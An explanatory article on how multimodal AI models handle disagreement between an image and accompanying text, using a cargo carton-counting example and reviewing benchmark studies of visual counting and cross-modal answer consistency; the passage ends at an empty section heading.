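# When pictures and text disagree: inconsistent readings of one situation by multimodal AI models

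## What it means for a picture and a text to disagree

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use such models to caption photographs, read charts and inspect medical scans, to take a few of the uses that Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on the subject, lists. The picture often comes with words about the same thing: a caption, a form, a report. Researchers speak of a modality conflict when an image and a text given together support different answers to one question. ("Modality" here just means the form in which information reaches the model.)

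In a constructed example, a photograph shows the front of a load of cartons, three columns wide and four tiers high, and the packing list reads "30 cartons, stacked five high". Suppose the load is two cartons deep. Then the figures on the list are consistent, since 3 × 5 × 2 = 30, but the photograph implies 3 × 4 × 2 = 24. The difference of six cartons is exactly one tier. Perhaps someone left a tier off the load, or perhaps someone wrote "five" instead of "four" and calculated the total from that, but the two sources don't contain enough information to tell which.

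### Real and apparent contradictions

A picture and a text conflict when they can't both be right, which takes more than giving different numbers. Suppose the list had said "24 cartons". The photograph shows only 12, but both sources can be right because the front row could hide a full second row. "Five high" does conflict with the photograph if the floor and the top of the load are both in the frame and four tiers fill the space between them, because there is no room for a fifth.

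On its own, without "five high", "30 cartons" conflicts with the photograph only if the stack is known to be two rows deep and the back row is no taller than the front. If the depth is unknown, a full second row and a half-filled third would bring the total to 12 + 12 + 6 = 30 cartons without changing the visible front. The figure of 24 also depends on an assumption, that the hidden row is full. The photograph therefore supports "four tiers" and "12 visible cartons" directly, and "24 cartons" only by inference.

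Computational linguists met the same problem with pairs of sentences. In *Finding Contradictions in Text*, de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) considered the logical standard, under which two sentences contradict each other if no possible world makes both true, but found it too strict to be useful. For example, "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" could both be true if each sold the other a boat, but most readers would want to know about the discrepancy. De Marneffe and colleagues instead count two sentences as contradictory if they concern the same event and are "extremely unlikely to be true simultaneously". A report that Pluto's moon is 25 miles across therefore does not contradict a report that Titan is 5,100 kilometres across. "Over 100" and "200" are also compatible if the reader treats "over 100" as a range.

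Mismatches often turn out not to be contradictions. Ritter, Downey and colleagues (2008), in *It's a Contradiction—No, it's Not*, collected pairs of sentences from the Web that looked contradictory and found, to their surprise, that most were consistent. For example, Mozart can be said to have been born in Salzburg or in Austria, and both are true. A program that flagged every mismatch in these pairs would have raised mostly false alarms.

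Differences in units are an obvious source of false alarms when comparing cargo counts. If one document counts pallets and another counts cartons, "10" and "200" can describe the same container. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2025), in *Inward manifest; information required; alternative forms*, avoids this by requiring carriers to report the lowest external packaging unit, so 10 pallets holding 200 cartons are recorded as 200 cartons. A packing list from elsewhere may not follow such a rule.

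The other common cause of disagreement is time. A list from the warehouse and a photograph from the dock describe the load on different days, and somebody may have removed a tier in between. De Marneffe and colleagues collected 131 contradictions from news, Wikipedia and similar material, and 29% of them depended on numbers. They name two main reasons why real texts contradict each other: information is updated, as when a death toll rises, and different parties hold different views of an event. If each figure is dated, many contradictions of the first kind can be explained as changes over time. Without dates, a reader cannot tell whether the load shrank or the list was wrong from the start.

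### How a vision-language model takes in both sources

Vo describes three parts: a visual encoder, a language model, and a mechanism that connects them. In the most common design, the encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. The encoder also passes information between patches, so each vector reflects the patch's surroundings as well as its own pixels. These vectors are called visual tokens, by analogy with the text tokens (words and fragments of words) that a language model breaks its text into.

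According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3, a model family from Google, divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which makes a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 vectors. It then averages neighbouring vectors to reduce the grid to 16 × 16, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens, each covering a square of 56 × 56 pixels. Four large tiers remain easy to distinguish at this resolution, but in a photograph of a full container, where a carton may be 30 pixels high, several cartons would share a token.

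The visual tokens then go into the prompt alongside the words. In the design that *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) presents as typical, they form one sequence with the text:

(v₁, …, vₘ, t₁, …, tₙ)

where the v's come from the image and the t's from the text. If the user pastes in the packing list as text, it arrives among the t's. If the user sends a scan of the list, it arrives as more v's. From this sequence the language model writes its answer one token at a time, at each step computing how probable every possible next token is, given all that came before.

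This process has no separate step in which the model compares the photograph with the list. The layers of the language model mix information from both, and a comparison can emerge there if training rewarded it or the instructions ask for it. Training mostly hasn't. Yan, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Inconsistency Reasoning (MMIR)*, observe that developers have trained and tested these models predominantly on images and texts that agree. A model does well on such data by treating the caption as another clue to what is in the picture, which is the wrong way to check a packing list.

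A disagreement between picture and text can leave a trace inside the model. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of four small models, and these classifiers could distinguish matching image-caption pairs from mismatched ones. They acknowledge that this does not show that the models use the information properly.

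### Three failures behind one wrong answer

Suppose a model receives the photograph and the list, and a user asks how many cartons are in the picture if the load is two deep. The model answers "30". Several different things may have gone wrong.

The model may have misread the photograph, counting five tiers when there were four. In that case it had no conflict to report, because its count matched the list. A model can also misread the text, especially when the text is a poor scan.

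Or the answer may depend on the format in which the facts arrive. Give the model a typed table of the load and it answers 24; give it a picture of the same table and it answers 30. This is cross-modal inconsistency, and it needs no disagreement between sources at all. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Consistency in Multimodal Large Language Models*, define its absence as follows. Let d be some data, q a question about it, and K a conversion from one format to another that preserves everything needed to answer q. A model M is consistent if

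M(d, q) = M(K(d), q)

for all such data and questions. In words: same information, same question, same answer. The condition on K is the demanding part. No typed description preserves everything in a photograph, so the authors kept to material such as equations, tables and passages of text, where a faithful conversion clearly exists.

A model can be consistent in this sense without being accurate. If it answers "30" to both versions of the table, it is consistent even though both answers are wrong. On one set of mathematical problems, Zhang, Li and colleagues found that the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4V, an older model, agreed across formats 92% of the time, though it solved at most 40% of the problems in either format. Inconsistency also persists in later models. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) tested 15 of them and found none that reasoned consistently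 across formats.

The remaining possibility is that the model correctly extracted "four tiers" from the photograph and "five high" from the list, then resolved the conflict without mentioning it. Several groups have found that models often do this in favour of the text. This is easy to miss because the answer reads smoothly, and users cannot count on a warning. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) injects misleading text into photographs, and the small model GPT-4o-mini marked only 13.9% of the altered cases as conflicts.

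All of these produce the same "30", but they call for different remedies. Sharper images help with misreading but not with a model that saw four tiers and deferred to the list. Telling the cases apart requires varying the input. One test is to show the model the photograph alone and ask for the number of tiers. If it answers "five", it misread the photograph. If it answers "four" alone and "30" with the list attached, the list made the difference, but the test doesn't show whether the model still read the photograph correctly and deferred to the list, or whether the list caused it to misread the photograph.

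### Kinds of conflict

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict*, sort conflicts by how the text misdescribes the picture. In an object conflict, the text refers to something that is not in the image, such as a cat when the image contains only a dog. In an attribute conflict, an apple might be red in the text but green in the image. In a relationship conflict, a cat might be on the table in the text but on the floor in the image. They use the same categories to organise the dataset on which they train models to handle these conflicts better.

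Their most general definition is that the information in the image differs from the information in the text. Read literally, this covers nearly every captioned photograph ever taken, since no caption records everything in the picture. The narrower definitions do the real work. An object conflict, for example, requires

Obj(T) ⊈ Obj(V)

which means that the objects in the text T are not all among the objects in the image V. The test runs in one direction only. A text may leave things out, but it may not add anything.

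That is sensible for questions about snapshots, but for cargo it both produces false conflicts and misses real ones. The cartons in the back row are on the packing list but hidden in the photograph, so a crude application of the formula would count them as a conflict. A packing list is also supposed to be complete, so a steel drum that appears in the photograph but not on the list should be reported, yet the formula does not count it as a conflict.

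A number such as "five high" is better put in a category of its own, as Yan and colleagues do, than treated as an attribute of the stack. Their benchmark consists of 534 webpages, slides and posters with planted errors of five types: quantitative discrepancies, factual contradictions, misattributed identities, clashes of context, and impossible times or places. All six models they tested in early 2025 had trouble with the numerical errors. Those models are now outdated, but the numerical category is the one that matters for cargo.

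So far the conflict has been between a picture and a text that somebody supplied, but either can also clash with the model's stored knowledge, meaning what it learned in training. In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore count three sources (image, text and stored knowledge) and three pairs that can clash. They define two facts as clashing if they cannot both be true in the given context. For example, a model may have learned that a certain manufacturer packs its cartons five high. Shown the photograph without the list, it might still answer "five", and the user would not find the error in any document because it came from the model's training.

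A study of this kind of conflict must first establish how a model answers without a document. Otherwise, a model that gives the document's answer might have given the same answer without it. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, asked the model each question five times with no document attached and kept the question only if all five answers agreed. They then supplied a passage that contradicted the agreed answer, either as text or as an image of the same text. Across 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the format of the passage affected how readily a model gave up its original answer.

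Tang and colleagues also distinguish between a conflict that is merely present in the input and one that affects the model's reasoning. The disagreement over tiers, for example, is irrelevant when the question is about the colour of the cartons. They call a conflict effective at a given step if the model relies on incompatible facts at that step. In their collection of more than 7,500 long chains of reasoning, between 78% and 90% of the samples, depending on the model, contained an effective conflict. They built the collection to provoke conflicts, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often effective conflicts occur in ordinary use.

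### What a good answer would be

The right answer depends on the question. "What does the photograph show?" is only about the photograph. A good answer is that it shows 12 cartons, three across and four high, perhaps with more hidden behind. The list is irrelevant here, and "five tiers" would be a mistake even if the shipper did load five. Hua and colleagues test whether models can report what one source contains when the other conflicts with it. They pair a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat" and ask either what is in the image or what the caption says. Each question has one right answer, and the other source is a distraction.

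"How many cartons arrived?" is a question about the world, and here the photograph and the list are only evidence. Either could be wrong. Hua and colleagues mention faulty sensors, human errors in reporting and deliberate attacks as reasons why inputs conflict in real settings. A good answer would be roughly that the photograph shows four tiers, which makes 24 cartons if the load is two deep and full, while the list gives 30 in five tiers. It would add that the difference is one tier, and that someone should count the load or find out when the photograph was taken. This answer doesn't give a final number, but it includes everything the user needs to get one. If the user has said that the list is authoritative, the model may answer "30", but it should still mention the missing tier.

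Not all researchers grade by this standard. In the dataset of Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, a user asks for the colour of a ball in a picture that has no ball, and the model should reply, "The image does not contain a ball". The dataset treats the picture as correct. In *CLASH* (2025), a benchmark of captions that contradict their images in one detail, either source may be wrong, and the correct multiple-choice option is "Conflicting information – cannot answer". A model that reports what the image shows therefore passes the first test and fails the second. Scores from such tests can't be compared without checking what each test counted as correct. "Cannot answer" also gives rather little information in the cargo case, where the sources agree on the width of the load and differ by a single tier.

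Shipping practice is a better guide. Carriers often accept loaded containers without counting the contents. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a carrier can mark the shipper's figure "SLAC", for "shipper's load and count", so that readers of the declaration know whose number it is. Vaguer wording such as "said to contain" is not allowed, and qualifying words do not relieve the ship's master of the duty to submit an accurate declaration. Similarly, it is good practice for an AI model to attribute "30" to the packing list, but that should not excuse miscounting the tiers in the photograph.

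## Counting stacked goods in a photograph

The number of tiers is the easiest thing to count in a photograph of an orderly stack, because every tier reaches the front. The total is much harder. A camera records only the surfaces that face it, and in a large stack most items have no such surface. Take a solid cube of identical boxes with n boxes along each edge. A photograph from straight ahead shows n² of the n³ boxes. A photograph from above one corner, with the top and two sides in view, shows

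n³ − (n − 1)³

boxes, since the hidden ones form a smaller cube behind the visible faces. For n = 4 that is 37 boxes out of 64, and for n = 10 it is 271 out of 1,000.

Even counting the visible boxes takes some care, because each must be counted exactly once and it is easy to lose one's place among the repeating edges of identical boxes. Counting tiers is easier because it only requires following one column from the floor to the top. The total also depends on the hidden rows, as in the cargo example, and errors in each dimension multiply. Someone who underestimates width, height and depth by 10% each gets 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73 of the true total, or 27% too few.

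### Estimating the total from volume

When most of the items are hidden, it is possible to measure the space they fill instead of counting them. Dumery, Etté and colleagues (2024), in *Counting Stacked Objects*, use the formula

N = γV / v

where N is the number of items, V is the volume of the whole pile including the gaps, v is the volume of one item, and γ, the occupancy ratio, is the fraction of V that the items actually fill. Suppose a pile of machine parts takes up 0.5 cubic metres and each part has a volume of 0.001 cubic metres. Dividing one by the other gives 500 parts. But if 40% of the pile is air, γ is 0.6 and there are only 300.

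To find V, the researchers take 30 to 60 smartphone pictures from all around the pile, reconstruct it in three dimensions and subtract the estimated thickness of the container's walls. They set the scale by measuring one object in the scene by hand. The item volume v often comes from the manufacturer's specification. They estimate γ from a single view, usually from above. A program converts this view into a depth map, which gives the distance from the camera at each pixel. If the camera can see far down between the items, the gaps are large and γ is low. The researchers trained a neural network on this relation with simulated piles, using a physics program to drop identical objects into boxes. The dataset has 400,000 images of 14,000 such scenes.

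The successor paper, by Dumery, Etté and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Counting of Stacked Objects in Industrial Inspection*, derives the formula. Let the function 1(x, y, z) equal 1 at points inside an item and 0 in the gaps. Its integral over the container is the volume that the items fill, so for N identical items

∭ 1(x, y, z) dx dy dz = Nv

Dividing both sides by V gives γ = Nv / V, which rearranges to the formula above. The formula is exact, but the count it gives is approximate when γ is estimated from the top of the pile and V includes the hidden parts.

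The method therefore assumes that the items are nearly identical, that their density is about the same throughout the pile, and that enough of them are at least partly visible. The density assumption held well in simulation, where the average γ for a whole box differed by less than 5% from the average for a smaller box at its centre. With simulated values for all three inputs, the formula explained 93% of the variation in the true counts but slightly overestimated large piles. A real pile can violate the density assumption if someone has taken items out of the middle, and the view from above may look the same.

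The errors are larger with real photographs. For a pile of 100 bricks, Dumery and colleagues estimated γ at 31.8% and the count at 73, which implies that the pile had about 230 times the volume of one brick (0.318 × 230 = 73). If that ratio was right, γ should have been about 44%. They also undercounted pasta (509 of 588 pieces), crosses (88 of 116) and chocolates (119 of 131).

The 2026 paper tests the volume and occupancy estimates separately, using a symmetric percentage error, which is the difference between the estimate and the true value divided by their average. The error was about 9% for volume and 29% for occupancy, so the method is less accurate at judging how densely the items are packed. The paper also adds 13 industrial scenes to the collection of photographs, but its tables of counting errors have the same figures as in 2024, so they provide no new evidence about accuracy in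 factories.

People also find these piles hard to count. The researchers held a contest in which 33 people made 1,485 estimates across 45 real scenes. The average participant's errors, summed over all scenes, came to 79% of the true total number of items, compared with 36% for the volume method. Averaging everyone's guesses before scoring them reduced the human error to 60%.

Dumery and colleagues conclude that their method far outperforms humans, but this depends on the measure. The true counts range from 19 to 20,063, so a few enormous scenes dominate any total across scenes. When every scene is weighted equally, the method's symmetric error is 53.3%, only slightly lower than the 57.9% for the averaged human guess. An error of 53.3% is also large, about what one gets by answering 58 when there are 100 items.

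Most participants reported counting along each axis and multiplying. That is the right procedure for cartons in straight rows, but it suits a heap badly, and participants who took longer did no better. Tightly packed cartons have hardly any gaps, so γ is close to 1 and the only difficulty in the volume method is estimating V, which requires views from more than one side. Neither procedure can give a reliable total from a single photograph of the front unless someone supplies the depth.

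### How vision-language models count visible items

Dumery and colleagues also gave their scenes to Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, a small vision-language model. Its errors added up to 100% of the true number of items, the same score a program would get by answering "zero" every time. Because the model was small and some items in the piles were hidden, this result doesn't show how well larger models count when every item is visible.

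Rong, Han and colleagues, in *UNICBench*, a benchmark presented at the CVPR 2026 conference on computer vision, tested 21 models on 5,508 questions about 5,300 images. The images range from a few aeroplanes to dense crowds. These are the results for five of the models, all from 2025:

| Model | Exactly right | Within 20% | Average error, 1–10 items | Average error, 11–100 items | Average error, over 100 items |
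|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 241B | 21.9% | 57.1% | 1.9 | 10.0 | 356.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.3% | 51.3% | 4.3 | 22.1 | 504.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 17.2% | 50.5% | 2.1 | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5 | 16.8% | 48.3% | 2.5 | 11.0 | 312.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.9% | 42.4% | 5.4 | 16.8 | 444.6 |

InternVL3.5 241B had the highest share of exact answers of all 21 models, but it was still wrong on nearly four images out of five. Rare but huge overestimates make the average errors larger than the typical error, though the models more often counted too few. The test conditions were also unfavourable, because the models had to answer with only a number and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Rong and colleagues suggest that the models were trained mainly to describe images and follow instructions, and rarely on images with every item marked. They also attribute missed and double-counted items to coarse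 visual tokens.

Spelling out the count can help a lot. Hou, Mi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Visual Enumeration Abilities of Specialized Counting Architectures and Vision-Language Models*, compared three ways of asking. The model either gave the total directly, or first listed a label for each object, or first drew a box around each object and labelled it. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and the open model Qwen3-VL on images with at most 40 objects. (Qwen3-VL couldn't follow the more structured instructions.)

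With the best prompt for each model, Gemini gave the exact count for 80% of synthetic images of well-separated solids such as cubes and spheres, Claude for 61%, Qwen for 30% and GPT-5 for 21%. Drawing boxes improved Claude's and Gemini's results considerably but made no significant difference to GPT-5's. On FSC-147, a standard collection of photographs for counting, Gemini was exactly right 51% of the time and the other three between 20% and 23%. Each additional object in these photographs raised the models' average error by 0.24 to 0.32 objects.

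The models gave almost no exact answers on a second collection of photographs, but Hou and colleagues found many of its official counts questionable. They recommend against using the collection, which seems right.

Uniform goods may be especially hard to count. When all the solids in the synthetic images had the same shape, Gemini was exactly right 53% of the time, against 70% when the shapes varied, averaged over the ways of asking. It also did better when the colours varied. Hou and colleagues suggest that differences in appearance help a model tell the objects apart, so that it is less likely to skip one or count it twice. A wall of identical cartons lacks these differences. The pattern does not hold for every model, since Claude did better with identical shapes, at 31% against 22%.

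Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, found what looks like the opposite result for colour. They tested four smaller open models from the Qwen, InternVL and Kimi families, starting with black circles on a white background and changing one property at a time. The size of the error relative to the true count was between 6% and 19% for objects in a single colour, depending on the model and the colour, and between 22% and 36% for multicoloured objects.

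The two studies used different models and asked different questions. Sengupta and colleagues got their figures with a prompt that named the colour of the objects to count, which may be ambiguous when the objects have several colours. Hou and colleagues asked for a count of all the objects regardless of colour, which is closer to what warehouse staff would ask. I don't think either result settles how colour affects counting in general.

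The effects of number and texture are clearer. In the images that varied the objects' colour, the relative error was 4% to 8% for fewer than ten objects and 14% to 40% for 40 to 50 objects. Cross-hatching on the objects produced the largest errors, from 36% to 80%. Printed labels and strips of tape also add many lines that are not the edges of cartons, although cartons differ from the cross-hatched circles in these images.

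Extended reasoning did not fix the small models' counting either. A version of Qwen3 that reasons at length before answering often got stuck in endless loops on images with more than ten objects. For the colour-variation images among these, it produced a usable number only 108 times out of 840.

All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't measure how well the newest models count.

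### Counting behind an obstacle

In an orderly stack, unlike a heap, the visible pattern helps a viewer infer what is hidden. Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested whether models can use such a pattern in *CAPTURE*. They took 924 photographs of objects in regular arrangements, such as cups in a grid, and covered part of each with a black box. The model had to give the total number of objects, assuming the pattern continued behind the box. They also made 1,250 simpler images of dots and squares. Their percentage error divides the difference between the estimate and the true count by the sum of the two, so it cannot exceed 100% and is half the value of the measure Dumery and colleagues use.

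People are very good at this. Three students, working on 100 covered images of each kind, had an average error of 3.8% on the photographs and 0.9% on the simple images. The average participant in the contest with piles had an error of 76.9%, on a scale where the students' 3.8% would be 7.6%. The tasks differ in more than one way, but the contrast makes sense because a few visible rows of a regular arrangement determine the rest.

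The models did much worse. The best of the six tested, OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024), had an error of 14.8% on the covered photographs, and the six averaged 27.6%. The box explains little of this error, since the same models averaged 22.0% when nothing was covered. On the simple images, the average error was 15.6% with the box and 11.9% without. The number of hidden objects affected the error more than the total number did.

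To find out where the errors came from, Pothiraj and colleagues gave three of the models the positions of the objects as a list of coordinates in text. When the list included only the visible objects, the average error on covered photographs fell from 25.7% to 17.3%. When it also included the hidden objects, the average error fell to 10.0%, and GPT-4o's error fell to 2.9%. The full list reduced the task to counting entries, so GPT-4o could count rather well once it no longer had to find the objects in the image.

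Filling in the covered area with an image generator helped much less. The average error fell only to 23.2%, and GPT-4o's rose slightly. The generator sometimes continued the pattern wrongly.

CountGD, a program built only to count visible objects, cannot infer what is behind the box. Its error rose from 3.2% on uncovered photographs to 10.3% on covered ones, but it was still more accurate than the vision-language models. When the researchers gave the models CountGD's count and let them add the hidden objects, the models improved but remained less accurate than CountGD alone, so ignoring the hidden objects gave a better total on average than letting a model estimate them.

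### Several answers about one photograph

A model contradicts itself about a photograph when its answers cannot all be true, for example when it counts four tiers and then confirms that there are five. GPT-4o did this within a single reply about one of the simple covered images. It described the pattern as a 2 × 2 grid, which has four squares when complete, but inferred four more squares behind the box and gave a total of eight. The correct total was six.

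In another case the reply was consistent but wrong. Shown a grid of cups with four rows and four columns, GPT-4o reported three rows of five, added two hidden columns and calculated 3 × 7 = 21. A reader who checked only the reasoning would find no error.

A model can also describe a scene well and count it badly. Dumery and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 Vision was very good at describing the objects and how they were arranged, though its counts were no better than answering zero every time. In the tests by Pothiraj and colleagues, GPT-4o chose the right pattern (rectangle, triangle or circle) for 79% of the simple covered images and the small open model Qwen2-VL for 86%, but Qwen2-VL's counts on those images were less accurate. A model may therefore correctly describe "a neat rectangular stack" and still give a total that no such stack could have.

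Changing the wording of a question can also change the count, and the difference in accuracy between two wordings gives a lower limit on how often this happens. Suppose two prompts about the same images have the same correct answers, and a model is right 60% of the time with one prompt and 10% with the other. Then its answers must differ for at least half of the images. The true share may be higher, because two wrong answers can also differ.

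Sengupta and colleagues asked InternVL3 to count the "distinct objects" in images of patterned objects, and it was exactly right 25.4% of the time. When they asked it to count the objects with a particular pattern, which all of them had, it was right 11.8% of the time. Its count must therefore have changed on at least 13.6% of the images.

The figures from Hou and colleagues imply a much larger share for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the synthetic solids, it was exactly right 61% of the time with the best of the three prompts, but only about 26% of the time averaged over all three. The other two prompts must then average about 9%, so at least one was some 50 percentage points behind the best. This means that on about half of the images or more, Claude gave different totals for the same picture depending on how the prompt told it to set out its count. Chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain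 such a large gap, since it would affect all three prompts alike.

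## Different answers to the same facts given as text or as a picture

A model can give different answers to the same question about the same facts when only the format changes. In an extreme case, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4V to add up the numbers in a given row and column of a table. It answered 93% of the questions correctly when the table was typed text, but 3% when the table was a picture. GPT-4V could read the pictures, since it transcribed every table correctly when asked to.

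Their definition of cross-modal consistency allows no exceptions, so in practice researchers measure how often the two answers match. For n questions in two formats, the consistency score is

C = (1/n) Σ cᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 if the two answers to question i match and 0 if they don't. GPT-4V scored 0.10 on the tables. It could not have scored higher, because a right answer never matches a wrong one, and with accuracies of 93% and 3% the answers must differ on at least 90% of the tables.

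The gap was smaller on other tasks. Accuracy fell from 100% to 74% on reading comprehension and from 64% to 44% on logic problems. The samples were small, with at most 50 questions per task. The model also had to answer without writing out any steps, which makes adding up a column harder.

### Three measures of consistency

A wrong answer about a picture of text may mean only that the model misread a word. Van Sprang and colleagues designed their test, REST (Render-Equivalence Stress Tests), to exclude such cases. The model first transcribes a picture of the question, then answers the question as text, as a picture, and as a mixture of the two, for example with the question in the picture and the answer options in text. The main results include only questions whose letters and digits the model transcribed perfectly. The pictures are also easy to read, with black type on white at high resolution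 and no more than 800 characters.

Most of the questions come from three public collections: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM-Symbolic (mathematical word problems). The researchers wrote a program to generate a fourth set, of equation puzzles. They use three measures:

- The render-equivalence rate is the share of all questions to which the model gives the same answer in all three formats.
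- The cross-modality failure rate considers only questions that the model gets right in at least one format. It is the share of these that the model gets wrong in another.
- Maximum modal coverage is the share of all questions that the model gets right in at least one format.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It answers seven the same way in every format, six correctly and one incorrectly. It answers two more correctly in only some formats, and it gives different wrong answers to the last one. The render-equivalence rate is 7/10, or 70%. The model answers eight questions correctly in at least one format but gets two of those wrong in another, so the cross-modality failure rate is 2/8, or 25%. Maximum modal coverage is 8/10, or 80%.

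The 70% includes the question that the model got wrong in the same way three times, and real scores also include such questions. On MMLU, GPT-5-mini gave the same answer in all formats to 85.8% of the questions. It was right in at least one format on 93.4% of the questions but wrong in another on 13.3% of those, so it was right in all formats on about 81%. It therefore gave the same wrong answer in every format to about 5% of the questions.

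### Results for 15 models

These are the results for seven of the models van Sprang and colleagues tested. The first two columns average the four sets of questions, and the other three cover only the equation puzzles.

| Model | Render-equivalence rate | Cross-modality failure rate | Puzzles right, as text | Puzzles right, as picture | Puzzles answered alike in all formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
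| GPT-5-mini | 90.7% | 8.7% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 91.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3% | 8.9% | 96.7% | 97.3% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 84.7% | 13.6% | 87.2% | 75.2% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3% | 26.0% | 65.3% | 62.0% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 54.3% | 40.3% | 42.7% | 49.3% | 13.3% |
| Phi-4 | 14.9% | 82.3% | 13.3% | 17.3% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 6.6% | 98.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

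The lowest scores are weak evidence about the effect of format, because a model that guesses would be inconsistent even if the format never changed. A program that guesses at random among four options is right at least once in three attempts with probability 1 − (3/4)³ = 37/64, or 58%, and right every time with probability 1/64. Its cross-modality failure rate is therefore 36/37, or 97%. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny had a rate of 97.8% on MMLU and was mostly guessing, since its accuracy was between 25% and 30% in every format.

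Phi-4's result on the word problems is more informative because those problems have no answer options to guess from. It solved 85.9% of them in at least one format but only 36.7% in all three, so for about half of the problems, whether it got the answer right depended on the format.

Even the most consistent model, GPT-5-mini, failed in at least one format on 8.7% of the questions it could solve. Text was sometimes the harder format. On MMLU, GPT-5-mini answered 89.3% of the questions correctly as text, so it missed about 4% as text but solved them in another format. Some of this inconsistency may be chance. The researchers made the models' output as repeatable as they could, but GPT-5-mini has no setting for this and may answer differently when asked the same thing twice. It also ran with minimal reasoning, and Claude Haiku and Gemini ran with extended reasoning turned off. Greater size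 helped only a little, as two larger open models, InternVL 78B and Qwen 72B, were still less consistent than GPT-5-mini.

Across all 15 models, accuracy was higher with text than with pictures. GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4% on MMLU with text and 77.0% with pictures. On the word problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 79.4% with text and 50.5% with pictures. Memorization is one possible explanation, because the three collections are public and any of their questions that appeared in training data probably appeared as text.

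The equation puzzles are new, which rules this out. In each puzzle, the model gets clues such as 2A + B = 15, where every letter stands for a whole number from 1 to 9, and must find the value of another expression. Nearly all the models transcribed the puzzles perfectly or almost perfectly, but their answers still differed between formats. GPT-4o-mini solved over 60% of the puzzles in each format but gave the same answer in all three formats for only 39.3%.

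van Sprang and colleagues conclude from the puzzles that models inherently do better with text. That seems too strong. Nine of the models did better on the puzzles with text and six did better with pictures, among them Claude Haiku, Gemini and Phi-4. There are only 150 puzzles, so many of the gaps amount to a handful of answers. Phi-4 had been far better with text on the public collections (47.0% against 31.4% on MMLU), so memorised questions may account for part of the text advantage there. They cannot account for the inconsistency in general.

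### Transcribing before solving

A model that reasons better about text could first turn the picture into text. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4V describe the picture and then answer from both the description and the picture. Accuracy on the tables rose from 3% to 93%, the same as with typed tables. It rose from 74% to 98% in reading comprehension, and from 28% to 50% on the harder of two sets of equations, where GPT-4V had trouble reading the notation.

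The results in REST were mixed. GPT-5-mini improved on all four sets of questions, but by at most 1.2 percentage points. Qwen2.5-VL 32B rose from 75.2% to 85.2% on the equation puzzles but lost 3.5 points on MMLU. GPT-4o-mini lost about five points on MMLU. The small model InternVL3 2B improved from 53.1% to 64.6% on the word problems but fell from 33.3% to 9.3% on the puzzles.

The difference in instructions probably explains why GPT-4V gained so much more. In the original condition it had to answer at once, so the transcription was the first text it could work with. The models in REST reasoned step by step in every condition, so they could already write down the facts they needed. The REST figures also leave out every question that the model could not transcribe, so transcription had no reading errors to fix. Transcribing first is worth trying for a scanned packing list, but the benefit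 has to be tested for each model and task.

### The look of the picture

van Sprang and colleagues also varied the appearance of the pictures. Their harder test, REST+, uses 1,085 MMLU questions, each as text and as ten different pictures. Nine of the pictures combine three fonts with three resolutions, and the tenth has coloured type. InternVL3 14B was the most consistent model, with a render-equivalence rate of 72.1%. GPT-5-mini fell to 67.6%, from 85.8% on MMLU in the easier test.

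Eleven answers have more chances to disagree than three, so this fall doesn't show that appearance matters. If each answer independently differed from the model's usual one 5% of the time, three answers would all agree on about 86% of questions (0.95³) and eleven on about 57% (0.95¹¹), which is lower than GPT-5-mini's rate.

Claude Haiku's render-equivalence rate fell from 76.3% at 200 dots per inch to 53.6% at 50. Most of the drop came from misreading, since the share of pictures it transcribed perfectly fell from 94.3% to 57.4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's render-equivalence rate stayed at about 71% at every resolution. The researchers report that higher resolution went with greater consistency even after they excluded misread questions.

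Changing the font changed most models' accuracy by less than two percentage points, even though one of the fonts was cursive. Colour had more effect. Unexpectedly, most models did better with red or yellow type than with black, and for several the relative improvement was over 5%. A person who can read both versions of a question would have no reason to answer them differently.

All these pictures show text, unlike a cargo photograph. In *CAST*, Dagan, Loginova and Batra (2024) ran a similar test with 100 pairs of related photographs and long, human-written descriptions of them. A model listed what two scenes had in common, using the photographs, the descriptions or both, and then judged whether its statements were true. GPT-4o-mini accepted 94% of the statements it had drawn from the descriptions when it checked them against the descriptions, but 73% when it checked them against the photographs.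 MiniCPM V2, a small open model, accepted 91% of the statements it had drawn from the photographs when it checked them against the photographs, but 50% when it checked them against the descriptions.

These gaps are weaker evidence than REST's, because the two formats don't contain exactly the same information. If a model sees that both cats are grey but the descriptions don't mention it, rejecting the statement is reasonable. A model could also pass the test without any understanding, since, as Dagan and colleagues point out, accepting every statement would make it perfectly consistent.

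### When the passage contradicts the model's memory

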